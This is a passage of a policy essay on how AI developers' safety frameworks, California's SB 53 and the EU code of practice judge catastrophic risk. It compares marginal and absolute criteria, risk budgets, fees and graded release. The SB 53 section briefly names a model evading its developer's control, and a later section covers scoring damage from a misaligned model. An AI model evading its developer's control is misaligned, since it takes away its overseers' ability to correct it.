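An appendix to the policy contains the promises to delay that remain. Anthropic makes them for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model does so if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. The appendix describes three situations:

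- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has one or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
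- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. This applies to less capable models too.

These promises don't cover the situation that motivates the argument, in which a careless rival is close behind. They also require Anthropic to delay only when it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence about every competitor, and it expects often to lack enough information. Anthropic can therefore go ahead when it is uncertain, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations as well.

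A delay under the first promise lasts only as long as the lead remains significant. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and considers a lead of under two months insignificant. If its rivals keep their pace and Anthropic can't make the required argument, it has promised to wait four months. That might give defenders enough time to prepare, but the safety problem could still be unsolved when the promise expires.

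Case 3 mostly falls outside the appendix. Even if Anthropic were a year ahead of everyone else, a model with an entirely new biological capability would trigger the promise to delay only if it also crossed the threshold for automated research.

That threshold also depends on a choice of baseline. In July Anthropic clarified that progress has to be faster than in the past. If progress would have been much slower without AI, but AI only kept it at a constant pace, the threshold would not be met on this ground. Anthropic chose this baseline because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a constant pace is weak evidence of that. But the first two promises then apply later than they would if the baseline were a world without AI tools.

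Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article that relays Financial Times reporting, says that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November. If a model had crossed the automated-research threshold, the promises about competitors would no longer be hypothetical, but the article is too weak a source to establish that one had.

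### The dispute over version 3

The best argument for Anthropic's change is that promising to stop even if others continue can put a developer at a disadvantage and achieve little. OpenAI's experience supports the first point. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with the first depending on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Such limits would work like an absolute criterion that applies to every developer. Anthropic similarly thinks outside bodies with authority over all relevant developers would probably be the best way to implement its recommendations.

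The pause also counts against the argument, because a leading company did stop by itself for a time. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticises version 3 for abandoning Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider criticism of the company by listing sacrifices it had made, including delaying Mythos and supporting California's SB 53. Mowshowitz agrees that these were sacrifices. They are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for safety, but a voluntary delay doesn't oblige it to delay the next model, when it may have more to lose.

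A company can also rewrite an unconditional promise before it becomes hard to keep, as Anthropic did. A conditional promise may be more believable because it is easier to keep, and it can help competitors cooperate. In the earlier example with two developers, each would withhold its model if it could trust the other to do the same, so a promise to match the other's caution could produce the best outcome. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has this form, but it applies only if there is strong evidence that all of them are careful, so a single careless or secretive company releases Anthropic from it.

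The change is therefore easier to defend as preparation for regulation than as a substitute for it. Anthropic's list of industry-wide recommendations shows what it thinks the rules should require if governments eventually make them binding on every developer. Without such rules, Anthropic keeps most of its freedom to go ahead when its rivals are careless, which is when the total risk is likely to be highest.

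### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework makes a similar argument about measures such as security against theft. Some of these measures benefit society much less if other developers don't adopt them, so the company treats them partly as recommendations for the industry and says its own adoption may depend on what others do. This reasoning is sound for a duplicate model, since a thief gains little from stealing it when an equivalent is easier to steal elsewhere. It doesn't justify relaxing security in Case 3, where there is no equivalent to steal.

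Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the danger. If the model gave significant help but didn't make the scenario possible, Meta would withhold it until Meta had reduced the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the strictest response depend on what else is available. If other open models count, the duplicate in Case 1 can't be unique and avoids that response, while a new capability in Case 3 could trigger it. In Case 2 the attack was barely possible before and remains very unlikely to succeed, so it's unclear whether the model "enables" it. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for which dangers to track, but OpenAI's baseline is much less likely to move because its example is 2021 tools.

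Microsoft and Amazon rely on uplift. Microsoft's baseline includes open-weight models, so an exact duplicate of one provides no uplift. Under Amazon's baseline, the result depends on whether "existing tools" include other AI models. Amazon also asks whether a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, and the model in Case 2 may be far from making that possible. In Case 3, the choice of baseline tools hardly matters because none of them offers the new capability.

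### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

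The rule excludes risks from information that people can get in substantially similar form from a public source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The baseline is therefore a world without foundation models. A developer can cite a textbook or a website to show that its model's answer adds nothing, but it can't cite a rival's open model, so the risk in Case 1 counts in full.

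The baseline changes over time. If somebody publishes a new laboratory manual, a model that repeats it becomes less dangerous under the definition. The result is less clear if an open model wrote the manual's text, because a court would have to decide whether the public website hosting it counts as a source other than a foundation model. The exception covers only information, so it doesn't excuse a model that carries out a cyberattack itself, or one that guides a beginner through mistakes a textbook can't anticipate.

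SB 53 counts the duplicate's risk but doesn't prohibit its release. Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, and the law requires them to follow what they have published. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company announced that its duplicate poses no such risk, but meant only that open models are equally dangerous, it might have difficulty defending the statement under California's definition.

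A company can publish one document to comply with the law and another for its broader promises. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense in the Responsible Scaling Policy and addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. Calvin calls Anthropic's separate framework weaker and says it contains nothing binding on the company's internal use of models. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies parts of its broader approach to particular regulatory duties. The clauses about competitors could therefore matter less in court than the shorter documents that companies write for regulators.

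### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer doesn't have to meet the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Stealing the less capable model would usually gain a thief less than downloading the open one.

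This exemption is narrower than a general marginal criterion because it covers only models less capable than the open model, which excludes an exact duplicate. It is also cruder, because a model that does worse overall could still be better at one dangerous task, and the developer would have to decide which capabilities to compare.

The safety part of the code instead requires developers to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, largely in terms of what a model can do, and to proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. This is an absolute criterion in form, though each developer chooses its own ceiling. But the code describes the danger from chemical and biological weapons partly as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, without stating a baseline. In Case 1, one developer could say that its model lowers the barriers compared with a world without AI, and another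 could say that open models have already lowered them. The omission is harder to interpret because the security exemption does mention open models. This suggests that open models don't excuse a safety risk, but the drafters didn't rule out the comparison either.

### What the texts leave undecided

The table applies the main rules to the three cases. Several entries depend on a reading that no regulator or court has yet confirmed.

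| Rule | Case 1: duplicate of open models | Case 2: tiny baseline | Case 3: new capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Still High in biology; safeguards may be weaker, but must exceed the rival's | High only if "significantly" refers to the ratio | Possibly Critical, with safeguards from development onwards |
| Anthropic, 2026 | May go ahead with a published marginal argument | Unclear whether attackers become "significantly" more likely to succeed | May go ahead if it finds the benefits sufficient |
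| Meta, 2025 | Avoids the strictest response if open models count | Unclear whether the model "enables" the attack | Development stops if Meta can't reduce the danger |
| California | Counts as a catastrophic risk; no ban | Counts only if the risk is "material" | Counts if material; no ban |
| EU code | Unclear whether open models excuse the risk | Counts if barriers fall significantly | Depends on the developer's own criteria |

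The hardest thing to settle in Case 1 is how close a duplicate must be. OpenAI forbids a meaningful increase in risk but doesn't say whether 1% or 10% of the model's stand-alone risk may be new. Anthropic requires a comparison with competitors but doesn't say what result would be good enough. No existing test can measure the overlap that precisely, so a company could sincerely claim to satisfy either rule with a model that adds a substantial risk.

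In Case 2, the same release could count as dangerous under the EU code but not under California's SB 53. A model that makes an attack a hundred times easier plausibly lowers the barriers to it, as the EU code describes. But a Californian developer could argue that a yearly probability of 1 in a million isn't "material". A court might disagree because of the severity, since SB 53 uses the same word for the risk of an incident that kills 51 people and the risk of one that kills billions.

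In Case 3 the baseline causes little trouble, since every rule treats the whole danger as new. But the rules don't set how much new danger a developer may accept. They also don't require developers to leave room for the risk from others' later releases, so they don't prevent risk creep.

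## Hybrid rules tested on the three cases

The rules in force don't define their key terms, so their verdicts in the three cases are uncertain. A rule with numbers would give definite verdicts. Hybrid rules use both an absolute and a marginal criterion, so that each might make up for the other's weakness. Four such rules, applied to the same five models, give four different sets of verdicts, and each rule gives at least one verdict that is hard to defend.

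### Four rules and five models

The rules use the same invented limits as before, at most 1 in 1,000 for stand-alone risk (S) and at most 1 in 10,000 for added risk (D).

- Rule A accepts a model only if it meets both limits.
- Rule B accepts a model if it meets at least one of them.
- Rule C limits added risk, but the limit shrinks as total risk (W) grows. A release may add 1 in 10,000 if the total afterwards is at most 1 in 1,000, and only 1 in 100,000 if the total is higher.
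- Rule D also allows an added risk of 1 in 10,000, but measures it from a fixed year before modern AI, as if the new model were the only one released since then.

Two of the test models are versions of Case 1. One is an exact duplicate of existing open models, and the other is a near-duplicate for which 5% of the stand-alone risk is new. The remaining three are the model in Case 2, the first developer's model in Case 3, and an identical model that a second developer releases after the first developer has published its model's weights.

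| Test model | S | D | Rule A: both limits | Rule B: either limit | Rule C: shrinking limit | Rule D: fixed year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, exact duplicate | 99 in 10,000 | 0 | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| Case 1, 5% new | 99 in 10,000 | 4.95 in 10,000 | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Case 2 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a million | accept | accept | accept | accept |
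| Case 3, first developer | 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| Case 3, second developer | 5 in 10,000 | 0 | accept | accept | accept | reject |

Every rule accepts Case 2 because none limits the risk ratio. They would accept it even if the catastrophe were human extinction, so any rule a regulator chooses needs stricter limits for worse catastrophes.

### Requiring both tests

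Rule A rejects the exact duplicate in Case 1 but accepts the one in Case 3, the second developer's model. Neither adds any risk, but only the Case 1 model exceeds the ceiling on stand-alone risk. Rejecting that model prevents no attacks, and honest users lose whatever it offers beyond the existing models. Answering this objection would require dropping Rule A's absolute test.

The rule also rejects the first developer's model in Case 3 and accepts the second's, though the two are identical. As long as a model must pass a marginal test, the verdict still depends on release order, even if the rule includes an absolute test too. A developer can exploit this by waiting for a less careful rival to release first.

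Rule A requires estimates of both S and D, and an error in either can change the verdict. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, independently of the other. Rule A would then wrongly block 19% of models that should pass both tests and let through 1% of models that should fail both. For Rule B, the figures would be 1% and 19%. In reality, both estimates depend on the same guesses about attackers, so the errors would often coincide and Rule A would protect the public less than this calculation suggests.

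A regulator can also build caution into each test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, describes comparing a threshold with either the average estimate of uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval. If a regulator does the same with added risk, a model with an estimate of 0.5 in 10,000 and an interval from 0 to 3 in 10,000 passes on the average and fails on the upper end. The Berkeley researchers think an interval that overlaps the threshold should lead to a larger study. The EU code of practice requires some safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out.

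### Accepting either test

Rule B allows the exact duplicates and rejects only the near-duplicate in Case 1. But it rejects that model, which adds 4.95 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, and accepts the first developer's model in Case 3, which adds 5 in 10,000. The near-duplicate fails the absolute test because of danger that already exists and would remain if its developer withheld the model. The two releases are almost equally bad for potential victims, so opposite verdicts are hard to justify.

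A developer under Rule B needs only one favourable estimate, so it can pursue whichever is easier to argue for. If its model resembles existing ones, it can claim that the overlap is almost complete. If the model has a new capability, the developer can claim that few attackers would manage to use it.

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that any limit on risk gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, require outside assessors, or assign different stages of an attack to different assessors. For a biological weapon, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps someone acquire the pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it. An assessor who sees only one stage is less able to steer the total towards a result the company wants.

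Rule B's main problem is that a release with stand-alone risk just below the ceiling can add ten times the marginal limit. Better estimates would not solve this. Rule B is the most permissive of the four rules, and total risk can grow fastest under it.

### An allowance that shrinks as total risk grows

On the five test models, Rule C gives the same verdicts as an ordinary limit of 1 in 10,000 on added risk. The two rules differ on near-exact duplicates. In Case 1, the total risk is already 1 in 100, so Rule C allows only 1 in 100,000 of added risk. A duplicate therefore passes only if about 0.1% or less of its stand-alone risk is new, compared with about 1% under the ordinary limit.

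No existing test can measure overlap that precisely, so the verdict would depend even more on who has the burden of proof.

US nuclear licensing is similar. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers both a plant's overall risk and how much a proposed modification would change that risk.

Rule C gives developers a shared reason to pay for better defences. If vaccines and outbreak monitoring reduced the total risk in Case 1 to below 1 in 1,000, the allowance for the next release could be ten times larger. But the rule also lets one careless developer shrink the allowance for everyone else. If its release raises the total from 9 to 12 in 10,000, every later developer's allowance falls by a factor of ten, however careful that developer has been. A company that has already released its own models might benefit from this tighter limit.

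The rule depends on W, the hardest of the quantities to estimate, because it covers every source of the catastrophe. Developers as a group gain from a low estimate. A regulator that puts the total at 9 in 10,000 instead of 11 in 10,000 may allow a release to add up to 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. A smoother formula would make such errors less important:

allowance = (1 in 1,000 − total risk before the release) ÷ 10.

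The allowance would then start at 1 in 10,000 when there is no risk and fall gradually to zero as total risk approaches the ceiling. Above the ceiling, only exact duplicates and models that reduce risk would pass.

Under either formula, the first developer in Case 3 may object that its model would bring the total to only half the ceiling. Rule C still rejects the model, to leave room for later releases that may never happen.

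### Measuring from a fixed past year

Rule D gives identical models the same verdict regardless of who releases first, because it measures the risk each model adds to the world of the same fixed year. If that year is before modern AI, the added risk equals the model's stand-alone risk, S. Rule D is therefore marginal in form but works like an absolute ceiling on S, with a limit ten times stricter than the one in Rules A and B. Both developers in Case 3 fail because of this stricter limit, and both would pass if it were 1 in 1,000.

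The rule is easier to apply than the other three in one respect, because the developer doesn't have to find out what its rivals' models can do. The developer only has to estimate the risk without modern AI and how much the new model adds to it, as in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. But uplift studies that compare a model with a web search will probably become less realistic over time, as it gets harder to find websites without AI-written instructions and participants who haven't learned from AI models.

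Defences also change after the baseline year. If better vaccines have since halved the danger, a calculation that assumes the old vaccines exaggerates the model's risk. A regulator can avoid this by fixing only the AI models in the baseline and updating everything else. It should also choose the baseline year while developers still don't know which of their models the choice will affect. In Case 3, for example, moving the year to just after the first release would let the second developer pass.

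Rule D remains open to the objection that it sometimes forgoes benefits without preventing any harm. It rejects the exact duplicate in Case 1 and the second developer's model in Case 3, though attackers could already download equivalent models in both cases. The rule makes sense if companies would otherwise exaggerate how closely their models duplicate others, or if it helps prevent the first dangerous release. But once an exact equivalent is openly available, patients and researchers lose the model's benefits because of a rule meant to influence other developers.

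### Twenty acceptable releases

Suppose twenty developers each release a model that adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of the same catastrophe by helping a different group of attackers. Each release is within the marginal limit, but together they bring the total to about 2 in 1,000, twice the ceiling. The table shows the largest total that each rule would allow if the risk started at zero and the models had no overlap.

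| Rule | Largest addition by one release | Total after twenty releases |
|---|---|---|
| A: both limits | 1 in 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 |
| B: either limit | 10 in 10,000 | about 200 in 10,000 |
| C: shrinking limit | 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100,000 | 11 in 10,000 |
| C with the smoother formula | 1 in 10,000, falling each time | 8.8 in 10,000 |
| D: fixed year | 1 in 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 |

Rule D does no better than Rule A here. Its fixed year stops dangerous models from entering the baseline, but the rule is still applied to each model without regard to the others. Rule C sharply slows the total's growth once it passes the ceiling, and only the smoother formula keeps the total below the ceiling.

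The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same problem for open-weight models, whose successive releases can add up to a substantial risk even if each increase seems acceptable. The Berkeley researchers are more emphatic, writing that judging each open release by what it adds to the previous one would be "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". They also warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily make the overall risk grow exponentially.

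Whether the growth is exponential depends on the rule. If each open release may be 10% more dangerous than the last, twenty-five releases multiply the danger almost elevenfold. If each release may instead add a fixed risk of 1 in 10,000, the total grows in proportion to the number of releases, so it grows exponentially only if that number does. Ten such releases in the first year, twenty in the second and forty in the third would add a total risk of 7 in 1,000. The Berkeley researchers expect more models every year, so their warning is still relevant under a fixed allowance.

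They still recommend using marginal comparisons to find "substantial" increases in risk over standard tools such as internet search, meaning increases that are more than merely detectable. They also advise developers to leave a margin of safety, especially for open weights. In one of their examples, the dangerous level is that of a human expert, and the threshold could be set halfway to that level.

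### Yearly caps and shared budgets

A regulator could limit the total risk that new releases add each year. With a yearly cap of 2 in 10,000, the accumulated risk would take at least five years to reach the ceiling, instead of perhaps a few months. But it could reach twice the ceiling after ten years if nothing reduced the danger from earlier releases. A yearly cap is therefore useful mainly if defences improve quickly enough to offset the risk added each year.

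A shared budget limits the total directly. If the budget is 10 in 10,000 and the first developer in Case 3 uses 5, 5 are left for everyone else. A company that withdraws a hosted model could get its share back. An open-weight release would keep using its share until defences reduced the danger, because nobody can withdraw the model. This would give developers a good reason to start with hosted access even if much of the budget were unused.

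*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) uses pollution rules to explain the difference between a baseline and a budget. Credit programmes set a baseline level of emissions for companies, but total emissions can still rise as the economy grows. Cap-and-trade limits the total and lets companies trade allowances within it. The paper proposes a yearly cap on the computation that companies use to run AI models for consumers, to encourage efficiency. Computation is much easier to count than the risk of a catastrophe, because computers can record how many operations they perform, while a regulator has to estimate how much of a risk budget a release has used.

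Existing work on risk budgets mostly concerns a single developer or system. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) suggests that a developer treat its risk tolerance as a budget to divide among different capabilities. A company that wants to improve its model's programming ability might allocate more of the budget to cyberattack risk and less to other harms. *CENTRY* divides the allowed risk of one AI system among its data, hardware and models. Neither explains how competing developers should share a budget. If ten developers each had a budget of 1 in 1,000, their combined risk could reach about 1 in 100.

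Somebody would have to decide who gets the shares. If the regulator gives them out in order of release, developers will race to claim them. An auction would favour companies that expect high revenue, though a free medical model might do more good than a profitable chatbot. Equal shares would give a small company with no dangerous model something to sell, but might leave too little for a release with unusually large benefits.

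Exact duplicates are hard to handle under all of these methods. If the second developer in Case 3 uses none of the risk budget, companies have a reason to let someone else go first. If it uses 5 in 10,000, the recorded risk is twice the actual risk. The regulator could assign half of that amount to the second developer and credit the same half back to the first, which would keep the total correct and share the burden. It would still have to decide how much the risks overlapped, and the second developer would have a strong incentive to overstate the overlap.

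A budget could also allow offsets. Under the established risk-management principle "globally at least equivalent", a new risk can be acceptable if an equal or larger reduction elsewhere offsets it. A developer that wanted to add 1 in 10,000 to the risk of a catastrophe might pay for outbreak monitoring that reduces the risk of the same catastrophe by 2 in 10,000. Offsets between different catastrophes would be much harder to justify. Ziosi and colleagues find no settled method for combining harms as different as cyberattacks, discrimination and mass deaths into one judgement about a model, so a regulator would do better to keep a separate account for each catastrophe.

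### Who could keep the account

A nuclear plant's operator can track every change to the plant. A draft principle in an NRC staff paper (1997) required increases in a plant's risk "and their cumulative effect" to be small, and under the NRC's later guidance an operator's risk assessment should reflect earlier changes. No single AI developer can track every change to the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic, because each knows something about its own releases, little about its rivals' and almost nothing about the attackers.

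A developer could keep the account only if its competitors trusted it with their test results. An industry body might do this for its members, but the members would all benefit from a low estimate, and outsiders would not be bound by it. A government agency is a better candidate because it has access to intelligence about attackers and can require companies to share information. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the risk falls on the public.

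*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a coordinator that would score deployments across the industry and use the scores to set safety requirements. The idea comes from banking, where regulators use risk estimates to set how much capital a bank must hold. To estimate how much damage a misaligned model could do, the coordinator would multiply the computation used in training by two factors between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for how many systems and people it can reach. The coordinator would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed, and a very capable model would never score zero, even in isolation.

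This score would work better for comparing models at one time than for adding up risk over many years. Both factors are relative to the rest of the industry, so a model's autonomy score falls when someone builds a more autonomous system, even though the older model is as dangerous as before. A cumulative total would need a fixed scale. The score also measures the possible damage from a misaligned model, so it doesn't measure how many terrorists would use one.

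A national account would also have to include foreign releases, which the country's regulator can't control. If a foreign company publishes a model that adds 20 in 10,000, that release alone immediately uses twice the budget. Refusing domestic models would still prevent further harm if they would help other attackers, but not if they exactly duplicated the foreign model. An international agreement would help, but releases from a country outside it could still exhaust the budget.

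### Charging for risk instead of capping it

A government could let developers add risk but charge them for it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory government insurance for AI developers, with fees based on the risk of each developer's systems. Developers would pay beforehand because no company could pay for an extreme catastrophe afterwards. If a release adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a million deaths, and the government values each life at $10 million (an invented figure), the fee would be $1 billion a year.

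Trout would set the fees by surveying experts, including those at the insured companies. To encourage honesty, he proposes using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answers and predict what others will say. They score better if their answers are more common than people predicted. This makes it harder for one company to gain by understating a risk. Companies might still distort the result by agreeing on their answers in advance, particularly if few outside experts know enough about the models to take part.

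With a fee, nobody has to decide which releases deserve a place in a budget. But a fee doesn't limit the total risk, because any number of companies can go ahead if they earn enough to pay it. Fees would also burden developers of open models, which may do a lot of good without producing much revenue. Koessler and colleagues raise a similar problem with measuring the benefits of AI by revenue, which may not reflect advances such as new scientific knowledge.

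### Graded answers

A model that fails one test doesn't have to stay unreleased. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk limit could instead require a developer to run more tests, inform its board or notify a regulator with the power to veto the release. A graded version of the two-test rule could have four outcomes:

- If a model passes both tests, the developer may release it with ordinary precautions.
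- If it passes only the marginal test, the developer may release it with safeguards at least as strong as those of the best comparable model. It must also state publicly that the model is dangerous in itself and that its case for release depends on what others have already released.
- If it passes only the absolute test, the developer starts with staged access so that defenders can prepare.
- If it fails both, the developer may not release it in that form.

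The exact duplicate in Case 1 could then be released with strong safeguards and a public statement, while the first developer in Case 3 would have to begin with staged access. The rule also makes the verdict depend less on release order. As long as the first developer gives access only to defenders, attackers don't have the capability, so a second developer publishing the same model would still add a risk of 5 in 10,000 and would have to stage its release too. If the first developer ignored the rule and published the weights, the second could again publish freely.

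The near-duplicate in Case 1 fails both tests as an open-weight model, but its developer could host the model instead of releasing its weights. If the hosted model's safeguards prevented 90% of the harm, its stand-alone risk would fall to 9.9 in 10,000 and its added risk to about 0.5 in 10,000, so it would pass both. Safeguards that prevented 80% of the harm would be just enough for the first developer in Case 3 to meet the marginal limit. These percentages are invented, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were that effective against determined attackers.

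Comparing a model's safeguards with the best model's is stricter than OpenAI's requirement to have stronger safeguards than a careless rival. But the condition is hard to apply to open weights, since attackers can undo a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. Almost no dangerous open model will qualify if hosted models count as comparable, but if only open models count, the best available protection may be too weak to matter.

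The public statement takes little effort and lets outsiders check the stated baseline and add the release to a cumulative account. It doesn't make the model safer, and it could become a formality if every company published the same paragraph.

### The open-weight framework of November 2026

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, also uses grades instead of a yes or no. In its green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if somebody modifies the model to cause harm, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by offering hosted access or giving the weights only to approved researchers. A model that crosses a red line for a particular danger, such as biological threats, stays unreleased until the developer re-evaluates it.

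Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend lower capability thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, since more people can misuse them and the developer can't intervene. They base the thresholds on four factors: where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do after modification, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous to publish today could therefore become acceptable once defences improve.

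The zones resemble an absolute criterion. Read literally, they conflict in Case 1 with the framework's position that mere duplicates add minimal risk, because a duplicate that crosses a red line still can't be released.

They also warn that small increases from successive releases can compound, and they ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. They don't set a numerical cap or say who should track the cumulative increase. Developers assign their own models to zones under the framework, so a developer could place a model that belongs in the yellow zone in the green zone by assuming that attackers are few or that society is well prepared.

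Grades don't remove the need for precise measurements either. Under the graded two-test rule, a duplicate in Case 1 may go ahead with a public statement if 1% of its risk is new but not if 2% is. Other industries make such boundaries less important by using two limits. An activity above the higher limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to make it safer. Between the two, the company must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. This standard requires a developer just inside a limit to keep improving its safeguards, though critics call it vague.
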